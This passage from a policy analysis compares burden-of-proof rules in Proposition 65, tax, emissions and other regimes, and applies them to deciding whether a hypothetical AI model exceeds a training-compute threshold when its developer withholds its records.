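Because the limits apply to what a person takes in, the business has to know how much of its product people consume as well as what is in it. In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*, a commentary on the 2025 ruling, Fortin estimates that one small french fry contains about 0.2 micrograms of acrylamide. At that concentration, a 100-gram portion contains 5 micrograms, and someone who ate one portion every 25 days would average exactly the limit.

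### Who can sue

The attorney general, district attorneys and some city attorneys can enforce the law. Anyone acting "in the public interest" can also enforce it after giving 60 days' notice, if no official has taken up the case. The penalty is up to $2,500 a day for each violation. A private enforcer who wins can keep a quarter of the penalty and recover reasonable lawyers' fees.

The enforcer needs some evidence to start, because the notice must come with a certificate of merit backed by facts. In December 2025 the state's health-hazard office warned enforcers that finding a plastic made from vinyl acetate in a product doesn't by itself show exposure to vinyl acetate, according to National Law Review's *Your Proposition 65 2025 “Wrapped”* (2026). But the enforcer doesn't have to show that the exposure exceeds the safe level. A note co-written by Ceniceros describes a case in which the plaintiff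 admitted having no such evidence, and the court still required the defendant to prove the level with credible scientific data. A dissenting judge argued that most defendants would settle even baseless claims because the science costs so much, and called this "judicial extortion".

The dissent wanted plaintiffs to have some evidence for a reasonable belief that a warning was necessary, much as the IRS needs some evidence before courts will presume its figure is correct.

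### Lead in baby food

The Environmental Law Foundation sued Beech-Nut and other companies over lead in baby foods, fruit juices and packaged fruit. It argued that a product needs a warning if it exposes a consumer to more than 0.5 micrograms of lead on any single day. The companies argued that exposure should be averaged over time.

Averaging exposure across days or batches can decide a case. Suppose a juice contains 4 micrograms of lead per kilogram and a child drinks a 200-gram glass every other day. Each glass contains 0.8 micrograms, which is over the limit, but the average is 0.4 micrograms a day, which is under it. Batches also vary. If three batches contain 6, 3 and 3 micrograms per kilogram, the average is still 4, but a glass from the first contains 1.2 micrograms.

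The companies' expert averaged the lead tests across batches and consumption over time, and the trial judge accepted this after a thorough review of the method (Haight Brown & Bonesteel's *Court Permits Averaging of Exposure in Prop. 65 Cases*). The appeal court agreed in March 2015. Millar explains that the averaging period must fit the chemical's "window of susceptibility", the time when exposure can cause the harm in question. In a later case about rice, the seller met its burden for lead in the same way (Steptoe's *Big Win for Defense in Prop 65 Food Case*).

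Averaging is in dispute again for cadmium. Greenberg Traurig's *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026) reports that dozens of cadmium cases have been combined to decide whether sellers may use averaging.

Beech-Nut shows that businesses can meet the burden of proof when they can measure the disputed fact. The businesses in that case also needed a favourable reading of what counts under the law. M's developer would be in a similar position if it had complete chip logs but disagreed with the regulator about which experiments to include.

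### Acrylamide in coffee

In 2010 the Council for Education and Research on Toxics, a nonprofit, sued Starbucks and dozens of other companies for selling coffee without an acrylamide warning. Nobody needed to prove that roasted coffee contains acrylamide, but the sellers had to prove that the amount was safe enough. After the first part of the trial, Judge Elihu Berle found that they hadn't shown that the risk was insignificant. They then argued that coffee's health benefits justified a more lenient limit, and in 2018 he found that they hadn't proved any benefit.

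Studies of coffee drinkers couldn't easily settle the first point, because they measure the effect of the whole drink. If coffee contains something protective, it could hide a small risk from acrylamide.

In June 2019 the state's health-hazard office adopted a regulation declaring that chemicals created by roasting or brewing coffee "do not pose a significant risk of cancer". The plaintiff filed eight motions challenging the regulation and argued that it didn't cover additives such as nuts and seeds. Berle denied the motions, held that additives were outside the scope of the case, and ruled for the sellers in August 2020 (Pillsbury). The sellers won again on appeal in October 2022.

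The coffee sellers won the acrylamide lawsuit because the regulation gave them a complete defence. The regulation covers the risk from coffee, not from acrylamide in general. *Coffee Distributors Win Prop.65 Acrylamide Lawsuit* (2020), from CalChamber, a business group that campaigns against the warnings, overstated the result when it reported that the sellers had "met their burden" of showing that acrylamide in coffee doesn't cause cancer.

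The coffee sellers had a harder task than Beech-Nut because scientists disagreed on the answer and no company had it in its files. Putting the burden of proof on the business makes more sense for lead in baby food than for a question like the coffee sellers'. M's compute is more like the lead, but a developer that had to prove its model *harmless* would be in the coffee sellers' position.

### Notices, settlements and fees

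Private enforcers sent more than 5,000 notices in 2025, nearly a fifth of them about bisphenol S in products such as receipt paper, according to National Law Review's *2025 California Proposition 65 Trends* (2026). Greenberg Traurig counted another 2,600 by July 2026. The official yearly settlement totals on the California Attorney General's *Proposition 65 Settlements by Year* page end in 2019.

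| Year | Settlements | Total paid | Average | Share for lawyers' fees and costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 582 | $26.2 million | $45,000 | 68% |
| 2017 | 688 | $25.8 million | $37,000 | 76% |
| 2018 | 829 | $35.2 million | $42,000 | 77.5% |

In 2018 the California Attorney General recorded $27.3 million in fees and costs and $6 million in civil penalties. Private enforcers keep a quarter of the penalties in the cases they bring, so they received at most $1.5 million in penalties, and the fees and costs were about 18 times that. Settlements can also require a warning or a safer product, and the totals don't include the value of those, so the high share for fees doesn't by itself show that the cases were worthless.

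The averages do show why a business might settle a case it would win. If testing and expert witnesses cost $100,000, a seller that is certain it is below the line still saves $58,000 by paying the 2018 average. A business that goes to trial and wins may not recover its money, either. Bondo proved at trial that its product was exempt, but the trial court refused its request for lawyers' fees, according to the California Court of Appeal.

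California Assembly's *AB 2577* (2026), an analysis of a bill sponsored by the attorney general, lists several settlements that protected nobody but that courts approved over the attorney general's objections. One, with the tuna company Bumble Bee, allowed exposure to mercury to increase without a warning. The bill would require every settlement of a failure-to-warn case to reduce the exposure or provide the missing warning, and would let courts approve a settlement while reconsidering the fees. It would not change who bears the burden of proof. The bill had no recorded opposition in the Assembly, but it is unclear whether it became law.

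### Safer products or more warnings

A seller can avoid both the warning and the lawsuit by removing the chemical. When researchers from the Silent Spring Institute, a nonprofit, and the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed companies, most of the manufacturers said the law had led them to reformulate products. Companies may exaggerate this, and interviews can't show how much exposure fell. But the California Chamber of Commerce, a critic of the law, described the same effect when it complained to the federal court that settlements over acrylamide made businesses "needlessly reformulate their products". Whether the changes were needless depends on whether the acrylamide was dangerous, which is disputed.

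Other sellers add a warning. Fortin writes that many put one on every food containing acrylamide to avoid lawsuits. The state's health-hazard office acknowledged years ago that acrylamide warnings could cause "warning fatigue" and turn people away from foods they need, and the California Supreme Court has accepted that the law can lead to "over-warning" (Farella Braun + Martel's *Court Of Appeal Upholds “Safe Harbor” Exemption From Prop 65 Warnings*). None of these sources gives a count of needless warnings, which would be hard to make because a seller that warns has no reason to find out whether it is below the line.

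The burden of proof was supposed to make businesses produce evidence, but they can avoid producing any by printing a warning. That is a serious weakness in a law meant to inform people. AI developers are less likely to accept the AI Act's duties just to avoid producing evidence about their compute, because those duties cost much more than printing a label.

Defenders of Proposition 65 have a good argument for putting the burden of proof on the business. The philosopher Cranor points out that laws on products already on sale tend to make the regulator prove that a product is risky. A regulator could never test many thousands of products for hundreds of chemicals. Under such a law, a seller would benefit from not testing its own products, whereas Proposition 65 gives it a reason to test them.

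Critics reply that private enforcers choose whom to sue, and that a seller's costs depend little on whether it is below the legal threshold. Both sides can be right, because the worst results come from combining the seller's burden of proof with private lawsuits, recoverable fees and no requirement that plaintiffs have evidence that the exposure is too high. A compute law could put the burden on developers but let only a regulator bring a case, and only after it has a credible estimate.

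### When the science is disputed

The acrylamide warnings eventually failed on free-speech grounds. Under the U.S. Constitution, a government can fairly easily require a business to state "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its products. If the statement is controversial, the government must show that the requirement directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary.

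The Chamber of Commerce sued in 2019 and won a temporary ban on new acrylamide lawsuits, which the federal appeals court upheld in March 2022. Inside Class Actions' *9th Circuit Upholds Preliminary Injunction Against Prop 65 Acrylamide Lawsuits* (2022) reports that California had already agreed that it "does not know that acrylamide causes cancer in humans". The state then rewrote the warning so that sellers could instead cite an official body's finding, such as the International Agency for Research on Cancer's finding that acrylamide is "probably carcinogenic to humans".

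In May 2025 the district court rejected that version too and made the ban permanent. It held that every sentence might be true, but readers would conclude that the food increased their risk of cancer, which scientists still dispute. Acrylamide clearly causes tumours in rodents at high doses. The Chamber's expert found no consistent link between acrylamide in food and cancer in 62 studies of people. The state's experts argued that such studies easily miss a real effect and that some recent ones had found a link with certain cancers. The court suggested that California could publish its own view on a website or in advertisements.

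California argued that it wasn't forcing anyone to speak, because a seller whose product is below 0.2 micrograms doesn't have to warn. The court answered that the seller still had to prove this at its own expense and could be sued anyway. Since the case began, enforcers had sent 686 notices about acrylamide and filed 92 lawsuits. The court therefore treated the warning as compelled whether or not the product was above the line.

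California appealed in June 2025, and the parties planned mediation for February 2026. It is unclear whether the mediation settled anything. Courts have also blocked warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate and for titanium dioxide in cosmetics. The latest ruling, in June 2026, concerns diethanolamine (DEA), an ingredient in shampoos and lotions. Greenberg Traurig reports that the attorney general conceded these warnings are unconstitutional, but Arnold & Porter's *Federal Court Permanently Enjoins Prop 65 Cancer Warnings for DEA in Cosmetics* (2026) explains that the agreed judgment expressly preserves his disagreement. The judgment doesn't explicitly mention private enforcers, and some have continued to pursue claims, according to National Law Review's *Proposition 65* (2026).

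These rulings are a limited obstacle for US compute laws. A developer that must tell a regulator how many operations a training run used can check the number and doesn't have to take a side in a scientific dispute. But a state might require M's developer either to prove that M was below the threshold or to announce that it was dangerous. The developer could then argue that neither the danger nor the estimate was settled, and that the cost of proof forced it to make the statement. The state would face less legal risk if it required the developer to report the figure and published its own assessment.

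## What the cases share and where they part

Proposition 65 requires a business to prove that it is below the threshold, while the methane programme only requires an oil company to answer a question. Most of the other regimes impose a burden between these two. The table omits the Digital Markets Act because ByteDance accepted that TikTok exceeded the Act's thresholds.

| Regime | Who must prove the figure | Standard of proof | What an outside estimate can trigger | What silence costs | How the regulated party can escape |
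|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably the Commission | Probably "more likely than not" | A request for information | A fine | Report a figure below the threshold, or rebut the presumption |
| California's SB 53 | The state | Preponderance | A lawsuit and demands for records | If the developer defies a court order, the judge can treat the fact as established | Produce records showing a figure below the threshold |
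| Digital Services Act | The Commission | Not stated | Designation, after ten working days for comments | Designation based on other information | Supply a better user count |
| US income tax | Usually the taxpayer | Preponderance | An assessment that courts presume correct | The assessed tax | Show that the figure is wrong or arbitrary |
| US wage law | Workers, who must prove that they did unpaid work | Preponderance, then a "just and reasonable inference" for the amount | Approximate damages | Damages based on the workers' estimate | Produce the exact hours, or show that the estimate is unreasonable |
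| US acid rain programme | Nobody, because a formula supplies it | None | Nothing | A substitute figure, sometimes several times too high | Run a certified backup monitor |
| EU emissions trading | The operator | Uncertainty of at most 1.5% to 7.5% for ordinary fuel | A conservative figure set by the authority, if the operator's report is missing | That figure | Submit a verified report on time |
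| US methane programme | The EPA, if it alleges a breach | About 98% certainty before it sends a notice, by one EPA description | A duty to investigate and reply | The EPA may publish the operator's name | Show an error, or search and report the result |
| Proposition 65 | The business | Probably preponderance | A lawsuit | Up to $2,500 a day for each violation | Prove that the exposure is low enough, print a warning or remove the chemical |

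### Model M under each design

Suppose that each design applied to training compute, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and that M's developer said nothing.

| Design | Result for M |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission can fine the developer for not answering. It can designate M if a court accepts the 69% probability, but not if the court prefers 42%. |
| SB 53 | The state can sue and demand the records. It probably wins if the developer defies the court. |
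| Digital Services Act | The Commission can designate M if the estimate is reliable enough. |
| Income tax | M is regulated, because an estimate from its chips and training time is enough for the presumption. |
| Wage law | The relaxed rule doesn't help the regulator. It covers the size of a violation, and here the dispute is whether there was one. |
| Acid rain | There is no result, because the formula needs the developer's own data. |
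| Emissions trading | M is regulated if the developer missed a deadline for reporting its compute. |
| Methane | The developer must reply, or hears nothing if the regulator has to be 98% sure first. |
| Proposition 65 | M is regulated. |

The designs differ mainly in how they treat a developer that does not open its records. If the developer does open them, every design puts M below the threshold when they credibly show 8 × 10^24 FLOP and over it when they credibly show 3 × 10^25.

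The approaches can still differ when records are hard to interpret. If M's developer couldn't separate exempt work, such as failed experiments, from the rest, it would probably lose under the tax or Digital Services Act approach. In California, the state would have to prove that enough of the total counted toward the threshold.

### Why silence costs more in some regimes

The regulated party usually has the best access to the evidence in all these regimes, so access alone can't explain why the regimes treat silence differently. The U.S. Supreme Court also refused to raise the standard of proof for employers merely because they control the evidence.

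A prior duty to measure, record or report the figure explains much more. Taxpayers, employers, power plants and online platforms all have such a duty, and an estimate or formula can replace a missing figure. Oil companies had no general duty to measure every leak, and the EPA could only require them to look for leaks. Proposition 65 is the main exception, because it puts the burden of proof on businesses that never had to test their products.

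Fault for the missing data matters little in these cases. The acid rain formula applies regardless of why a monitor failed, and blaming the paint store for missing invoices didn't help Portillo. M's developer has a weaker excuse than Portillo or a plant with a failed monitor, because it is withholding a figure that it probably has.

The consequences also differ. A power plant with a high substitute figure has to give up a few more allowances, while the EU's AI Office can order a provider to take a model off the market, according to Gao (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. Such an order would be hard to justify with an estimate like M's, because the provider would lose customers who may not return if the estimate proves wrong.

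### The cost of producing evidence

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, offer an economic theory of who should have the burden of production. They assume that both sides can get the same evidence and know what it shows. The side with the burden then presents the evidence only if it helps, and the other side never needs to. To keep costs down, a court should put the burden on M's regulator only if

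probability that M is over the line × regulator's cost of showing it < probability that M is under the line × developer's cost of showing it.

At 69%, the regulator should have the burden only if its costs are less than 45% of the developer's (0.31/0.69). At 42%, the limit is 138%. The regulator's costs are probably much higher than either limit, since it has to get the records from an unwilling developer, so under the theory the developer should have the burden.

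But if nobody has estimated a model, and only 1% of all models are over the line, the regulator should have the burden unless its costs are at least 99 times the developer's. The theory therefore supports shifting the burden once an estimate singles out a model, but not making every developer prove that its models are under the line. Courts often do something similar. Hay and Spier give the example of job discrimination cases, in which the employer must explain a dismissal after the workers show that it treated similar employees differently.

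Hay and Spier also explain why silence can be informative at any standard of proof. Suppose a court knows that a defendant has a perfectly reliable video of an event and that he expects to lose without showing it. If he doesn't show the video, the court can infer that it would have hurt his case. A developer's job logs are similar evidence, but the inference is weaker if the developer may be withholding them to protect trade secrets.

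The theory fits tax law fairly well. Hay and Spier argue that taxpayers have the burden of proof because they have better access to evidence about their own finances. They cite the first *Portillo* decision. The IRS lost on the disputed cash payments in that case, but the theory can explain that result too. Portillo had no easy way to prove that he hadn't received cash, while the IRS could have checked Navarro's tax return.

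Hay and Spier also recognise that putting the burden on the defendant can encourage baseless suits, as under Proposition 65. Their main model leaves out settlements, which Hay analyses in a companion article. It also assumes that the regulator knows what the evidence shows, but M's regulator doesn't.

### Which mistake does more harm

Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, criticises treating 50% as the natural standard. A doctor wouldn't wait for a 50% probability of illness before prescribing a cheap, safe treatment, but might want far more certainty before risky surgery. For rules about future conduct, such as licences and merger approvals, Kaplow weighs the harm a prohibition prevents against the benefits it sacrifices, so the right probability can be far above or below 50%.

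Applied to compute, this gives the same *p*\* formula and clarifies what *E*, the cost of wrongly exempting a model, includes. Suppose the duties cost a developer *B*, and prevent harm *H* if its model is over the line. Wrongly regulating a model costs *B*. Wrongly exempting one allows the harm but saves the cost of the duties, so *E* is *H* − *B*, and

*p*\* = *B* / (*B* + *H* − *B*) = *B* / *H*.

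If a wrongful exemption does three times as much harm as wrongful regulation, the duties prevent four times as much harm as they cause, and *p*\* is 25%. An estimate of about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, with tenfold error bars, is then enough to act. A regulator who acts on it would be regulating a model whose estimate is well under half the threshold, and would be wrong about three out of four models with that estimate.

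Kaplow's analysis also helps to choose between the 69% and the 42%. He argues that decisions about future conduct should take account of how common harmful and harmless cases are, as a doctor does when reading a test result. With the earlier correction for how rare large models are, a model with an estimate of 3.9 × 10^24 has only about a 9% chance of being over the threshold. The regulator would need an estimate of about 10^25 to reach 25%. M's estimate is high enough with or without the correction.

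Punishment for past conduct is different because its main purpose is to influence what people do beforehand. A low standard of proof deters more violations but also discourages harmless activity, which Kaplow calls chilling. A fine for failing to notify the Commission could therefore need a different standard from the duties themselves.

None of the regimes openly lets an authority impose duties on a 25% probability that a threshold has been crossed. EU emissions trading comes closest, because the authority's conservative estimate doesn't have to be more likely right than wrong. Proposition 65 gets a similar result by shifting the burden of proof, and the methane programme avoids the problem by requiring much less.

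### Making the authority prove the figure

An authority that has to prove its case has a reason to investigate properly, and the IRS had no such reason in Portillo's case. A developer below the threshold also shouldn't have to defend itself whenever someone publishes a bad estimate.

Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, finds that when a dispute is about one party's conduct, putting the burden of proof on the other party creates the strongest incentives. Hay and Spier partly disagree, because in their model the burden doesn't affect conduct if the legal standard is efficient and both sides know the evidence.

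The best objection is that M's developer can win by hiding its records. Stronger incentives are little use if the authority has no evidence to present. Holding the authority to a high standard of proof might not protect honest developers either. Kaplow points out that a stricter standard can lead to more violations and so to more investigations, including some of innocent people.

This arrangement works best where the authority can force a developer to disclose its records, as a California court can. Where the authority lacks that power, the arrangement mostly protects developers that withhold them.

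### Making the developer prove it is below the line

Cranor's defence of Proposition 65 is even stronger for compute than for chemicals, because a developer can add up its computing operations without settling a scientific dispute. If the developer had to prove the figure, the regulator would rarely need outside estimates, and errors in those estimates would matter less.

Small firms can reasonably object that most models are far below 10^25 FLOP and that proving this could cost a small developer more than it costs a large one. A simple exemption would help by letting a firm with few chips show how many it owns and rents instead of opening its job logs. At 40% utilisation, 100 NVIDIA H100 chips would take almost eight years to perform 10^25 operations. A firm with 3,000 chips could reach the threshold in about 96 days, so it would need better evidence. Either firm would still find it hard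 to prove that it hadn't used someone else's chips.

Developers abroad may ignore the rule. A report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and that much of this use is hard to track. A regulator could declare such a model over the threshold and still have no way to make its developer comply or to recall the copies. Outside estimates are easier for these models because the parameter count is public, though the amount of training data may still be secret.

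### Making an estimate open the records

Under the methane programme's approach, the developer must respond to a credible estimate, but the authority still has to prove any breach. The AI Office also began by asking questions. Mätzler reports that it titled its first letters "Simple request for information".

The main advantage is that a needless request does little harm. If it does one-fiftieth as much harm as failing to ask about a model over the threshold, then *p*\* is 1/51, or about 2%. Even after the correction for how rare large models are, an estimate of about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP with tenfold error bars would justify asking.

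Developers may object that the records contain trade secrets. The regulator can reduce the risk of exposing them by asking first for the total and the hours of chip use, and for more detailed records only if those figures are inconsistent.

An estimator could also be careless or biased. It might favour a company that funds it, or look harder at famous developers than at obscure ones. Certification and blind tests, like those for methane, would help. A biased estimate could still cause needless work, but it couldn't impose the safety duties by itself.

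A developer might prefer paying a fine to disclosing its compute, which would leave the regulator with only the estimate. The law could let the regulator treat the estimate as correct if the developer still refuses after a final warning, much as an emissions authority sets a figure when an operator misses its deadline. With that addition, this looks like the best arrangement, because it puts the heavy burden only on developers that could have answered and chose not to. It still wouldn't catch a developer that gives a plausible false figure.

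### Checking reported compute

If someone could verify every developer's figure, estimates would be mostly unnecessary. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that organisations declare how much large-scale AI compute they own and how they use it. Declaring ownership is less sensitive than declaring use, and a regulator could compare the declared amount with chip sales. False declarations about use are difficult to detect.

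*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could prove that it had not trained a model above a threshold. The developer would verify what all its chips had done, without revealing the details, and show that the total matched their capacity. Suppose M's developer had 5,000 H100 chips for 120 days, or 14.4 million chip-hours, and proved that 5.5 million went into training M and most of the rest into serving customers. Reaching the threshold would take about 6.9 million, so M is below it if no more than 10% of the chips' time is unexplained.

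*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this method, called compute accounting, as moderately feasible and less than a year away. One difficulty is that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a developer could honestly report 10^25 FLOP when its chips had performed 1.5 × 10^25. The law would have to specify whether repeated calculations count toward the threshold.

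*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates cloud billing records as a check that is ready to use now, but they don't cover chips that a developer owns. Software that recognises AI training from signs such as power and network use has reached 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against developers trying to fool it. H100 chips already count their operations, but the counters are for debugging and don't resist tampering. Secure metering inside chips could take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

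*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record evidence of what a computing cluster does, but it does not cover undeclared hardware, so hidden chips would remain a problem. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside leading AI companies. Those teams could help by asking about training runs directly, but only at companies the EU had already decided to watch.

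### Thresholds on firms instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate large AI developers instead of individual models. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Like Ansari, they think training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability, and they also think it is getting harder to define. For example, states could disagree about whether to count the work lost when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point. Developers could also adjust their compute accounting to stay below the threshold.

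CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, by contrast, calls compute "relatively straightforward to define, measure, and verify". That may be true of a single training run with good records, but Ball and Ramakrishnan have the better argument for models that developers keep changing.

Spending, like revenue, is easier to prove than compute, and a high spending threshold would spare small firms. Disputes about individual models would also matter less, because a covered firm's smaller models would fall under the same rules. But someone would still have to decide which salaries and experiments count as advanced AI research. A private company might not publish its accounts, so a regulator could again have to start from an estimate.

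Companies might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few large developers. They admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous models from smaller firms.

M may be one of those models. At $2 per chip-hour, 2 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $28 million, so a developer could train 35 such models in a year without spending $1 billion on chips. A firm-level threshold could therefore exempt M's developer even if no one found out how much compute M used.

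Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider combining the two kinds of threshold. If a law covers developers that pass either one, the regulator can rely on whichever figure it can prove. SB 53 requires both high revenue and high compute for its heaviest duties, so California still has to prove the compute figure.
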